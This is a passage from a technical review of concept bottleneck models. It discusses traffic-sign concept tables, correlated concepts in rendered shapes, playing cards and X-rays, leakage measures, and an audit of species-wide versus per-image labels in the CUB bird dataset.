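Before training any of these networks, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues looked for pairs of classes that a single wrong concept could confuse. They measured the Hamming distance between rows, the number of columns in which they differ. Yield and Road work differ only in "construction site", so their distance is 1. If the network for that symbol misses it on a Road work sign, the remaining concepts match Yield exactly. The same is true of nearly all the triangular warning signs, each of which is a white triangle with a red border and one symbol.

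The two kinds of sign look different in a way the table had left out: the Yield triangle points down, and the warning triangles point up. Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues replaced "triangular" with two concepts:

| Class | White | Red border | Pointing up | Pointing down | Construction site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Road work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both classes used to have a 1 under "triangular". They now differ in both of the columns that replaced it, so the distance between them rises by 2, from 1 to 3. The increase is the same for every other warning sign.

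To estimate the effect, they took the correct concept labels, flipped up to 5 per cent of them at random and predicted the class from the altered labels. With one triangular concept, accuracy on Yield fell much faster than on other classes as the errors increased. With two triangular concepts, most of that difference disappeared.

The change removes a dangerous mistake but does not recover the lost information. If the system misses the construction symbol, its prediction of "white, red border, pointing up" is one step from Road work and two from Yield. But it is also one step from the ice warning and most other warning signs, so the system can identify the sign only as a warning sign. Pedestrians and Children crossing also remain one step apart, which Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues consider unlikely to affect safety.

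A larger distance protects a class only if the concepts fail independently, as the randomly flipped labels did. In the benchmark, Yield is the only triangle that points down, so the labels for "pointing down" are identical to the labels for the class Yield. A network trained on them could respond to the empty white interior instead of the orientation. If snow then covered the symbol on a Road work sign, "construction site" would change from 1 to 0 and "pointing down" from 0 to 1. If "pointing up" relied on the presence of a symbol, it would also change from 1 to 0, and the three errors together would turn the concept values for Road work into those for Yield, despite the distance of 3 between them.

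### Concept scores as safety evidence

*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) considers a car that drives itself on the motorway and returns control to the driver when it recognises a Road work sign. Missing the sign is dangerous, so the manufacturer needs a documented argument that this will rarely happen. The paper proposes a concept bottleneck model as part of the evidence, because engineers can then state requirements for the concepts as well as for the class.

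They used sequential training with derived concept labels, and rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 before passing them to a second, small network that predicts the class. Over 50 training runs, the bottleneck averaged 97.34 per cent class accuracy, compared with 99.06 per cent for an ordinary network with the same backbone. They rounded the scores to prevent leakage, and suspect that this also caused part of the lost accuracy.

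For one model, they counted how often the class and the complete list of concepts were right on the 12,630 test images:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Class wrong | 0 | 285 |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues call a model internally coherent if most images fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells. They find the 57 images in the top-right cell most worrying, because the answer is correct but the stated concepts don't properly explain it. The zero is a modest achievement, because each class has its own row and the second network only has to learn which class belongs to each of 43 lists.

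A lookup solution would have perfect coherence by this measure. Its concepts are all correct exactly when its class is correct, so the top-right cell would be empty as well. A lookup solution that combines the ordinary network with the table would also get every concept right on about 99 per cent of the test images, compared with 97.3 per cent for the bottleneck in the count above.

The concept requirements have the same weakness. Four of them require the model to detect "construction site", the white main colour, the red border and the triangle, each on a sufficient share of Road work images. All four labels are 1 on every Road work image. A model that recognises the sign and then looks up its concepts will meet these requirements whenever it detects Road work often enough, so they would add nothing to the original requirement on the class.

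Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge, as one threat to their study's validity, that it is hard to tell whether the model has learned each concept when the concepts are strongly correlated. Their argument depends on the model having learned each one.

The most accurate bottleneck model misclassified one Road work sign in the test set as Yield. It failed to detect the construction symbol but got the other concepts right. The two classes have a distance of 1, so a single wrong concept is enough to confuse them. The paper also proposes rules for use on the road, such as requiring exactly one main colour, exactly one shape and at most one border colour. These rules catch a Priority road sign for which the model detected no colour or shape. They don't catch the misclassified Road work sign, because a white triangle with a red border and no symbol is a valid sign.

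In another case, the model mistook an ice warning for Keep right. It missed four concepts (white background, red border, triangle and ice symbol) and wrongly predicted three others (blue, round and arrow). Costa de Araujo and colleagues blame the poor quality of the photograph, and they may be right. But if the model detected each concept separately, a poor photograph would be more likely to produce an incomplete description than a complete and correct description of a different sign. The pattern fits a model that recognises the whole sign and then fills in the concepts that belong to it.

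A third image shows the sign that ends an 80 limit. The model classified it correctly but also predicted a red border, which this sign doesn't have. The paper suggests that the dark background caused the error. However, the benchmark's other round white signs with an 8 and a 0 do have red borders, so a model that used those features as a proxy for the border would make the same mistake. Changing only the photograph's background would help to decide between the two explanations.

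### Sign designs missing from the training data

*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) applies the held-out-class test from the animal experiments to real traffic signs. It uses 244 sign designs from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, describes each design in five groups of concepts, and holds out 49 designs in each of three rounds. The table of descriptions includes the held-out designs, so a model that reads the concepts correctly could still name them.

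Ngo and colleagues compared a concept bottleneck model, which predicts all concepts from the whole image, with a set of isolated readers, each of which sees only the part of the image it has to describe. Their method is close to the reject option. It removes every design that conflicts with the predicted concepts and certifies an answer only if exactly one is left.

On held-out designs, 99.8 per cent of the bottleneck's certified answers were wrong. The isolated readers reduced this to 67 per cent, which Ngo and colleagues still consider far too high. Most of the remaining errors came from misread pictograms. On computer-drawn birds, where the parts are larger and the table is correct by construction, the same approach reduced the share of wrong certified answers from 93 to 0.4 per cent. Hiding the rest of the image can therefore work very well when each part is easy to read.

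Distances help to explain why signs are harder. If every alternative to the certified answer conflicts with at least d of the predicted concepts, a wrong certificate requires at least d misread concepts. But nearly every held-out sign has a neighbour at distance 1, so misreading a single symbol can produce another valid sign. Even at distance 2, all 29 certificates for held-out signs were wrong. In 16 of them, one reader had misread both the pictogram and the text, so the two apparent errors had a single cause.

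They first filled in the table automatically from the names of the sign designs, then compared it with sample photographs and had to correct 728 of 2,000 entries. A person can write the table for the 43 German classes by hand in an afternoon, but with several hundred designs from many countries, the table becomes a source of wrong labels.

Some signs don't fit a class-concept table because two signs of the same type can have entirely different contents. *SignReasoner* (2026) deals with one such kind, direction signs that carry road names and arrows. Its training data include 5,000 sign photographs. A multimodal model, which handles both images and text, first described the colours, shapes and patterns in each photograph, and a manual stage followed. Each description belongs to a single image, so descriptions can differ within a class. But the photographs were all clear, so a description of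 what a sign shows will mostly agree with a description of what such signs usually look like.

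## Rendered shapes: what is learned when two concepts occur together

Octagonal signs without the word "STOP" are so rare that photographs seldom show whether a network can distinguish "octagonal" from "STOP". A graphics program can draw any combination a researcher wants. Heidemann and colleagues used one to render scenes from six solid shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces). Each shape is a concept, and each image contains two to four shapes. The researchers chose each object's size, material and colour at random, so none of these properties could help to predict a shape.

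The program records what it draws, so every image has its own correct concept labels. If a concept predictor fails on these images, wrong labels can't be the reason. Heidemann and colleagues trained only the concept predictor, a standard image network with one output per shape, and left out the class. This rules out a lookup solution, so the proxy for a shape has to come from something else in the scene, such as another shape.

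### How much correlation a network tolerates

They measured the association between two shapes by the Pearson correlation r of their labels, which is 1 if the shapes always appear together and 0 if they appear independently. If each shape appears in half the images, a fraction (1 − r)/2 of the images contains exactly one of the two. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 5 per cent, or 500 images in a full dataset of 10,000.

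Suppose the icosphere output responds to the torus instead of the icosphere. It is then wrong only when exactly one of the two shapes is present. On test images with the same correlation r as the training images, its accuracy is therefore (1 + r)/2, or 95 per cent when r is 0.9. Heidemann and colleagues therefore rendered another test set in which the shapes are uncorrelated, where the same output would be right only about half the time.

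Networks were trained on datasets in which the correlation between torus and icosphere ranged from 0 to 1. On the uncorrelated test images, accuracy for the torus stayed high throughout. Accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, and began to fall at lower correlations when the networks were trained on only 50, 40, 30 or 20 per cent of the images.

The small number of training images that contain only one of the two shapes helps to explain this. With 2,000 training images and a correlation of 0.9, only about 50 show an icosphere without a torus. Once a network detects the torus, learning the icosphere too reduces the training error only on the few images that contain one shape without the other. The icosphere also seems to be harder to learn, since it needed more training images even when the shapes were uncorrelated.

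### Three tests for ordinary datasets

Real datasets rarely come with a test set in which the concepts are uncorrelated, so Heidemann and colleagues propose three other tests. In the formulas below, cᵢⱼ is 1 if image xᵢ shows concept j and 0 otherwise, and ĉⱼ(xᵢ) is the network's output for that concept.

Concept removal accuracy measures how often the answer changes from "present" to "absent" when someone removes the concept from the image:

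removalⱼ = #{i : cᵢⱼ = 1, ĉⱼ(xᵢ) = 1, ĉⱼ(xᵢ without j) = 0} / #{i : cᵢⱼ = 1, ĉⱼ(xᵢ) = 1}

The # sign means "the number of". An icosphere output that responds to the torus does badly on this test, because the torus is still there after the icosphere is removed. A graphics program can leave out an object and render the scene again, but a photograph usually needs editing by hand, so Heidemann and colleagues recommend the test for photographs mainly as a first look at a few examples. The test can also pass a network that should fail. If the icosphere output is "present" only when the image contains both a torus and an icosphere, removing the icosphere changes the output every time.

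The pointing game uses a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a score. If Sᵢⱼ is the map for concept j on image i and Mᵢⱼ is the set of pixels that show the concept, the accuracy over n images is

pointingⱼ = #{i : the highest point of Sᵢⱼ lies in Mᵢⱼ} / n

This test requires the outline of the concept in every test image and a trustworthy saliency map. Heidemann and colleagues advise caution because such maps have known flaws. The test suits objects that are spatially separate. It would be much less useful for "red" and "octagonal" on a stop sign, since both concepts cover the same plate and a hit for one is often a hit for the other.

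The remaining test needs only concept labels. For a pair of concepts, it divides the test images into those where both are present or both absent (agreeing images) and those where only one is present (differing images). It then compares the balanced accuracy, BA, in the two groups:

gapⱼ = BAⱼ(agreeing) − BAⱼ(differing)

BAⱼ = ½ (share of images with j that the network marks "present" + share of images without j that it marks "absent")

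An icosphere output that only tracks the torus scores 100 per cent on images where both shapes are present or both are absent, and 0 per cent on images with only one of them. A network that detects each shape separately should have a gap near zero between these two scores. However, the more closely the two concepts are correlated, the fewer images contain only one of them, and at a correlation of 1 there are none.

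Heidemann and colleagues tried all three tests on a network trained with half the data and a torus–icosphere correlation of 0.89. They already knew from the uncorrelated images that the network did poorly on the icosphere. All three tests showed signs of this problem, but accuracy on a standard test set with the same correlation as the training data did not.

### Every pair at a correlation of 1

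Heidemann and colleagues tested whether the torus and icosphere were a special case by building a dataset for each of the fifteen possible pairs, in which the two shapes always appeared together. Some of the accuracies on uncorrelated test images are shown below, in per cent and averaged over three training runs, with the correlated pair in bold.

| Always together | Cube | Sphere | Cylinder | Cone | Torus | Icosphere |
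|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and torus | **44.0** | 99.5 | 77.2 | 99.9 | **100.0** | 99.3 |
| Cylinder and cone | 74.2 | 99.7 | **44.5** | **98.5** | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Torus and icosphere | 99.3 | 82.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | **99.5** | **43.1** |
| Cube and sphere | **66.1** | **78.4** | 97.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Sphere and icosphere | 98.9 | **72.5** | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | **72.0** |
| Cone and torus | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | **67.2** | **77.5** | 99.4 |

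Heidemann and colleagues conclude that the network learns either one of the two shapes or both partially. It usually learns the cone and the torus, perhaps because they look distinctive, but it learns each less well when they are paired with each other.

The numbers also fit a simpler description, in which the network learns a single detector and uses it for both outputs. The two outputs have identical training labels, like identical columns in the traffic-sign table, so nothing in training makes them differ. If they always give the same answer, exactly one is right on every image that contains only one of the shapes, and both should normally be right on the rest. The two accuracies should then add up to 100 per cent plus the percentage of images that contain both shapes or neither.

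If the test images contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, chosen at random, the two shapes in a given pair are both present or both absent in 44.4 per cent of them, so the predicted sum is 144.4. The actual sum lies between 142.6 and 146.2 in all fifteen rows, whereas two working detectors would give nearly 200. The variation between training runs is also almost the same for both shapes in every pair, as it would be if any increase for one came with an equal decrease for the other.

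On this reading, the detector shared by the cube and torus responds to the torus. The one shared by the sphere and icosphere may respond when either shape is present, or only when both are, since each rule would give about 72 per cent on both shapes. Calling the sphere "partially learned" might then be misleading, because the network may have no separate representation of it.

The table also shows lower accuracy for shapes outside the correlated pair. When the cube always appears with the torus, accuracy for the cylinder drops to 77.2 per cent, even though the cylinder's labels are correct and uncorrelated with anything. Accuracy for the sphere also drops when the network fails to learn the icosphere. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that similar shapes normally share features, so a network that never learns what a cube looks like lacks features that would have helped it to recognise cylinders.

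### Separate networks and heavier weights

As one remedy, they trained a separate network for each shape. This recovered most of the accuracy lost on shapes outside the pair, which supports their explanation. When the cube and torus always appeared together, accuracy for the cylinder rose by 21.1 points, to 98.3 per cent. When the torus and icosphere always appeared together, accuracy for the sphere rose by 17.2 points.

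Using separate networks didn't solve the problem within the pair. In the cube and torus dataset, the cube gained only 0.1 points. In the cone and torus dataset, the torus gained 14.6 points and the cone lost 11.2, so the change was mostly in which shape the network learned.

The other remedy gives more weight to errors on the differing images. Training then minimises Σᵢ wᵢ · lossᵢ, where wᵢ is 1 for an agreeing image and some larger number for a differing one. Heidemann and colleagues combined this with separate networks and obtained these accuracies on uncorrelated images, in per cent:

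| Correlated pair | Correlation | Shape tested | Equal weights | Heavier weight | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 0.88 | Icosphere | 93.4 | 97.0 | 12 |
| Cube and cone | 0.89 | Cube | 91.9 | 95.2 | 12 |
| Torus and icosphere | 0.94 | Icosphere | 71.9 | 80.6 | 14 |
| Cube and cone | 0.94 | Cube | 75.6 | 83.2 | 18 |

Weighting helps substantially but does not solve the problem completely. At a correlation of 0.94, only about 3 per cent of the images contain just one of the two shapes, if each shape appears in half of the images. A weight of 14 raises their share of the total weight to about 30 per cent, but the network is still trained on the same few hundred of them. At a correlation of 1, there are no such images to weight. Choosing the weight is also difficult, because the accuracies in the table come from uncorrelated test images, which someone working with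 photographs would usually not have.

### The same tests on birds and road signs

Heidemann and colleagues also compared images where two attributes agree with images where they differ in a dataset of bird photographs with 112 attributes. As the correlation between two attributes rose, accuracy on the differing images fell. For strongly negative correlations the pattern reversed, as expected, because images where the two attributes agree are then the unusual ones. The rendered shapes showed the same trend, although the correlations in the bird dataset were not controlled. When the researchers edited a bird's bill out of a photograph, the network still predicted attributes of the bill with high confidence.

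The evidence from traffic signs is limited, because only two of the 18 testable pairs had a correlation above 0.6. The gap seemed larger for those two, but the margins of error were wide. Even a small gap wouldn't rule out a lookup solution, because the comparison can show when one concept is used as a proxy for another, but not when the class is used as a proxy for both.

"Number 1" and "number 2" had the highest correlation of the 18 pairs, at 0.64. The digit 1 appears on the 100 and 120 speed limit signs, and the digit 2 on the 20 and 120 signs. Accuracy for "number 2" was lower on signs with only one of the digits, while accuracy for "number 1" was about the same in both groups. This suggests that the network detects the 1 properly and partly infers the 2 from it.

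However, removing the 1 from the images barely changed either score, while removing the 2 changed both, as if the 2 were the evidence for both concepts. The results also varied a lot between the five training runs, and in some runs neither digit seemed to matter. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the network uses other features, or combinations of concepts that comparing pairs can't capture.

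The test images may also contribute to the conflict. Every sign with a 2 but no 1 is a 20 limit, and every sign with a 1 but no 2 is a 100 limit. The accuracy comparison therefore partly measures how well the network distinguishes these two signs, which it could do from the number of digits alone.

### Playing cards with exact labels

Furby and colleagues come to a more hopeful conclusion. Their images show three playing cards on a random background. The cards are the concepts, and the class is the rank of the hand in Three Card Poker, such as "pair" or "flush". They made three versions of the dataset, each with 10,000 images, and in all three a card has the label "present" only if it is visible:

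- random cards: three cards drawn at random from all 52
- poker cards: balanced numbers of each kind of hand, so some cards appear together more often than others
- class-level poker cards: one fixed hand for each of six classes, using only 11 different cards

They trained ordinary concept bottleneck models and traced each concept score back to the pixels with a saliency method called layer-wise relevance propagation. For each concept, they calculated the share of the positive relevance on the three cards that fell on the card the concept names. An even spread would give a third. The impurity score in the last column compares how well one concept predicts another in the predicted scores and in the true labels. A score of 0 means there is no difference.

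| Version | Concept accuracy (%) | Positive relevance on the named card | Impurity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.93 | 70–80% for most cards | 0.21 |
| Poker cards | 99.91 | 70–80% for most cards | 0.19 |
| Class-level poker cards | 99.99 | Low for most cards | 0.26 |

The version with the highest concept accuracy has the worst grounding. In the class-level version, the two and the four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, so their labels are identical. The four of clubs appears in two hands, alongside different cards, and its score did depend on the right card. So did the score for the four of spades, which also appears in two hands.

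The result for random cards is supported by accuracy on new hands as well as by saliency maps. There are 22,100 ways to choose three cards from 52 and only 7,000 training images, so most of the test hands must be new to the model. It still got nearly every card right, which it couldn't have done by memorising hands. This is much stronger evidence than high concept accuracy on 43 familiar road signs.

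Furby and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models can learn meaningful features if the concept labels are accurate and the concepts appear in many different combinations. The cards support the need for varied combinations but provide little evidence about accuracy, because the labels are exact in all three versions, including the one where most concepts failed. A version with varied hands and deliberately wrong labels would have tested the role of accuracy directly. Heidemann and colleagues' shapes also support the need for varied combinations, since correct labels did not help when two shapes always appeared together.

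Furby and colleagues also tested chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, where software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. They used 13 observations as concepts, counting uncertain ones as present and unmentioned ones as absent. Concept accuracy was about 75 per cent. Even for the best concept, less than 40 per cent of the positive relevance fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. The saliency maps differed from one concept to another, but when Furby and colleagues gave the images class-wide labels instead, the maps for all the concepts in an image highlighted much the same area. X-rays differ from playing cards in too many ways for us to tell how much of the weaker result comes from the labels.

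### From rendered images to photographs

A score can depend on more than the right object even when the labels are exact and the concepts are independent. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on simple images of triangles and squares whose shapes varied independently. They then used an algorithm to search for changes outside an object's region that would alter the prediction for that object, and it succeeded in at least 40 per cent of cases. This test is harsher than removing a shape, because the search may produce images unlike any in the training data. A model could fail it and still work well on ordinary pictures.

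A more realistic experiment varied how many combinations of four objects appeared in the training images. Predictions for one object stopped depending on the others only when the images included about 75 per cent of the possible combinations. When they included 50 per cent, the concept error was 25 per cent, and Raman and colleagues argue that more images of the same combinations wouldn't help. A class-concept table allows only one combination per class, so the 50,000 traffic-sign photographs contain only 43 combinations.

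Everyday photographs offer more variety, but often not much. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 2,209 images in one dataset that show skis with a person and 29 that show skis without one. They measure how much a classifier depends on the person by dividing its average predicted probability for "ski" when a person is present by its average when no person is present. This is close to the agreeing–differing comparison, but uses only images that contain skis. A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), again found 18 of the 20 most biased categories, though sometimes paired with a different concept.

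Singh and colleagues also give the rare images more weight, using the square root of the ratio between the two counts. For skis, this is √(2,209/29), or about 8.7. They found that weighting alone can be inadequate, so they also change the network. When an image shows skis without a person, half of the features receive a constant value and no training signal, so the other half has to learn to recognise skis without relying on the presence of a person.

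Raman and colleagues tested the weighting that Heidemann and colleagues proposed and found that it didn't make concept scores depend more on the right region, either in bird photographs or in photographs of everyday objects. It also failed on their images of triangles and squares, which is less surprising because those images had no correlation to correct. In the bird photographs, it did reduce the effect of irrelevant regions, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat. These results don't contradict the gains on rendered shapes, since Raman and colleagues covered or altered parts of images instead of measuring accuracy on new combinations. Photographs also contain many correlated pairs at once, and Heidemann and colleagues acknowledge that they tested weighting with only one pair.

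A correlation in photographs can also be worth learning. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, note that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, and show that such relationships can help a model estimate uncertain concepts when a person corrects others. If the tail is out of view, the wings are reasonable evidence for its colour. The correlation becomes a problem when someone treats a score inferred from the wings as an observation of the tail.

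Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested separate networks directly on realistic images of new combinations. For *SUB*, they used an image generator to make pictures of known bird species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model with one network per concept, as Heidemann and colleagues had proposed, detected the new attribute only 0.39 per cent of the time, compared with 40.8 per cent for an ordinary bottleneck model trained independently. The model with separate networks marked the old attribute as absent every time, but a model that marked every attribute as absent would do the same. Human volunteers identified the new attribute 94 per cent of the time.

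## Birds: class-wide attribute labels against what each photograph shows

A class-concept table suits traffic signs because every sign of one type has the same design. Birds of one species vary more, since males and females can have different plumage and young birds can look unlike adults. A perched bird may also hide its legs, tail or belly from the camera. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), the standard image dataset for concept bottleneck models, has concept labels for each photograph as well as for each species, so researchers can measure how much the difference between the two matters.

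CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about 59 per species. For each photograph, one worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged 312 yes-or-no attributes and rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). The dataset also records the positions of 15 body parts and whether each is visible. Researchers can use these records to check whether a concept score depends on the right part of the bird.

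### From one worker's answers to a vote

The workers were not bird experts, and many attributes are hard to tell apart. Koh and colleagues mention bellies that some workers called red and others rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left 112. Later work mostly uses these species-wide labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) adopts them because the original labels are so noisy, but warns that the vote can make a model less fair.

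Suppose an invented species has 60 photographs. Its legs are black, but long grass hides them in 20 of the photographs, so workers mark "black legs" in only 40. Its wings are brown in the 15 photographs of young birds and grey in the rest. For a photograph of a young bird standing in long grass, the labels would be:

| Concept | Worker's label for this photograph | Label after the vote |
|---|---|---|
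| Red crown | 1 | 1 |
| Black legs | 0 | 1 |
| Brown wings | 1 | 0 |

The vote has added a label for a concept that isn't visible in the photograph and removed the label for one that is. If a concept predictor gives "black legs" a probability of 0.1 because no legs are visible, its training error is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 under the usual formula. If it infers the species from the red crown and gives 0.9 instead, the error is only about 0.1. Training therefore rewards the predictor for using the crown as a proxy for the legs. Saralajew and colleagues show a real photograph with the same problem, in which the bird's leg colour and size can't be judged but the species-wide labels include both.

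A vote can also fail when workers see the same colour but name it differently. If 45 per cent of them call a belly red and 40 per cent call it rufous, neither colour passes 50 per cent and the species gets no belly colour.

### How often the labels disagree

In their audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-wide labels with the labels for individual photographs for all 112 concepts. The two sets of labels agreed on about 82 per cent of the image–concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to answers that workers had rated as definite removed nearly half of the pairs but raised agreement only to about 84 per cent, so uncertain answers explain little of the disagreement.

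In 64 to 65 per cent of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present but the species-wide label was 0, as with the brown wings in the example. Disagreements over parts the worker couldn't see fall within the remaining third or so, which is about 6 per cent of all pairs, so hidden parts are not the main cause either.

Saralajew and colleagues argue that a predictor that relied on the evidence in each photograph would match only about 82 per cent of the species-wide labels, so a much higher concept accuracy must come from recognising the species. Published models do score much higher, with Koh and colleagues reporting about 97 per cent. But some disagreements between the workers' labels and the species-wide labels are workers' mistakes that the vote corrected, so a predictor that saw birds more accurately than the workers could exceed 82 per cent without recognising the species.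 The argument is more convincing for the 6 per cent of pairs in which the species-wide label is 1 and the worker did not see the attribute. Even if all the errors of a model with 97 per cent accuracy fell on those pairs, it would still predict "present" for about half of them.

Another result from the audit supports the vote. Ordinary bottleneck models trained on the workers' labels scored 80 per cent on new labels of the same kind, but 84 per cent on the species-wide labels, which they had never seen. We would expect this if training averages out individual mistakes, as the vote does, but also if the models partly recognise the species and predict its typical attributes. Both scores overstate how well the models recognise concepts, because most concepts are absent from most birds. On the workers' labels, these models had an AUC of only 0.64, where random guessing gives 0.5.

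### How well the concepts identify the species

If a bottleneck model classifies birds by their concepts, its accuracy should depend on how well those concepts identify a species. To estimate this, Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from a worker's 112 answers alone. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 0.5 per cent of the time, so the answers contain a lot of information, but papers on concept bottleneck models often report accuracies above 70 per cent.

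Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5 per cent as the middle of an approximate reference range rather than as a ceiling. The workers' answers contain mistakes that an image model need not repeat, and a yes-or-no answer discards detail that a concept score can legitimately express, such as how red a wing is or how much of it is red. They take accuracy far above 37.5 per cent as a reason to find out where the extra information comes from.

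The same calculation would be useless with species-wide labels. Each species has its own combination of the 112 labels, so a classifier could name every bird correctly by looking up its combination. The same list of concepts therefore allows an accuracy of 37.5 per cent when the labels describe each photograph and 100 per cent when they describe the species.

### Leakage and how to measure it

One possible source of the extra accuracy is leakage. A concept label is 0 or 1, but a concept score can take any value in between, and the class predictor can use the differences. If the score for "black wings" were always 0.97 for crows and 0.91 for blackbirds, a person would read both as "present", but the class predictor could use the gap to tell the species apart.

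Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage by mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Cᵢ is the true label for concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it and Y the class, there are two forms:

task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

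Leakage occurs when the model's version of a concept reveals more about the class, or about another concept, than the concept's true label does. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a separate score for each form. Leakage is hard to estimate when a representation consists of many continuous numbers, so *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses artificial data, where researchers can set the amount of extra information and check whether a measure responds to it.

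In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed task leakage by training models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays through a bottleneck with only one concept. For the last of their ten concepts, a classifier that received the concept's true label had an error of 0.80. A bottleneck model whose concept and class predictors were trained jointly had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. One concept can't contain that much information about the grade, so the predicted concept score must have carried other information. When they trained the concept predictor before the class predictor, the error was 0.75, close to the error with the true label.

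With 112 concepts, the usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the species from a finished model's concept scores. If the model is more accurate than the probe, it may be using information that the scores don't contain. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before training the probe shows how much of the species information is in the fine differences between scores.

This matters most for concept embedding models, which output a score for each concept but give the class predictor a list of numbers, called an embedding, for that concept. Each concept has one embedding for "present" and another for "absent", both computed from the image, and a person who corrects the concept switches from one to the other. The embeddings give the class predictor more information than 112 single scores would, but a person who reads only the scores doesn't see the extra information.

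Saralajew and colleagues trained both kinds of model on both kinds of label and obtained these species accuracies, in per cent:

| Model and training labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, species-wide | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Embedding model, species-wide | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Bottleneck, per image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
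| Embedding model, per image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |

With per-image labels, the embedding model is 15 points more accurate than a probe on its scores. A probe on the embeddings closes the whole gap, so the information missing from the scores is in the embeddings. The ordinary bottleneck predicts classes from its scores alone, so its gaps of 1 and 4 points may only mean that the probe learned differently from the model's own class predictor. Saralajew and colleagues accept this as a partial explanation.

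Rounding concept scores removes a lot of information from models trained on per-image labels, but almost none from models trained on species-wide labels. Engineers sometimes round the scores to prevent leakage, as Costa de Araujo and colleagues did for traffic signs. This can't help much when the rounded scores already identify the species.

The species-wide labels also complicate the definition of leakage. Together they determine the species, so no list of scores could reveal more about it than they do. Whether a model leaks therefore depends on which labels we accept as the truth, and the audit's comparison with 37.5 per cent makes sense only if the truth is what a person can see in the photograph.

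### Four routes into the concept scores

A concept score can contain information about the species even if nothing bypasses it. Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that allow this:

- Receptive field: this is the area of the image that can affect a feature. In common backbones it covers most or all of the picture, so a score for wing colour can draw on the head or the background.
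- Shared features: most models compute all concept scores from the same list of numbers, which encourages features that help with many concepts at once.
- Magnitude: the usual score for concept i is wᵢ · g(x) = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos θᵢ, where g(x) is the list of image features, wᵢ the list of weights for the concept and θᵢ the angle between them. A large ‖g(x)‖ raises many scores together, however well the features match each concept.
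- Class supervision: joint training can push the concept scores towards whatever separates the species.

In a separate experiment, Saralajew and colleagues removed both magnitudes from an ordinary bottleneck, leaving only the cosine. Concept accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.6 per cent, but species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 per cent. They conclude that the magnitudes carried information about the species. That may be true, but another of their networks used only cosines and shared features, and a probe still recovered the species from its scores 65 per cent of the time. Removing magnitudes evidently doesn't have to remove most of the species information, and part of the drop may come from how the bottleneck's class predictor was trained.

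### Restricting the network to small patches

To compare the other routes, Saralajew and colleagues built a model whose parts they could swap. Its backbone computes features at many positions in the image. At each position, the model computes the cosine similarity between the features and a learned vector for each concept. A concept's score is its highest similarity anywhere in the image. A probe then predicts the species from these scores.

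They replaced ResNet50, a standard backbone, with BagNets, networks in which each feature depends only on a small square of pixels. A 33 by 33 square covers about 2 per cent of an image 224 pixels wide. All the models in this table learned from species-wide labels, and the accuracies are percentages.

| What each feature can depend on | Features for each concept | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
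|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| Whole image | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2 | 20.6 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |

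The receptive field has the largest effect. When it shrinks from the whole image to patches of 33 pixels, the accuracy of species predictions made from the scores falls from 72 to 43 per cent, so much of the information about the species came from outside any single small patch. Some of that information was legitimate, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing or the pattern on a back, and concept accuracy fell as well. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that swapping backbones may change more than the receptive field.

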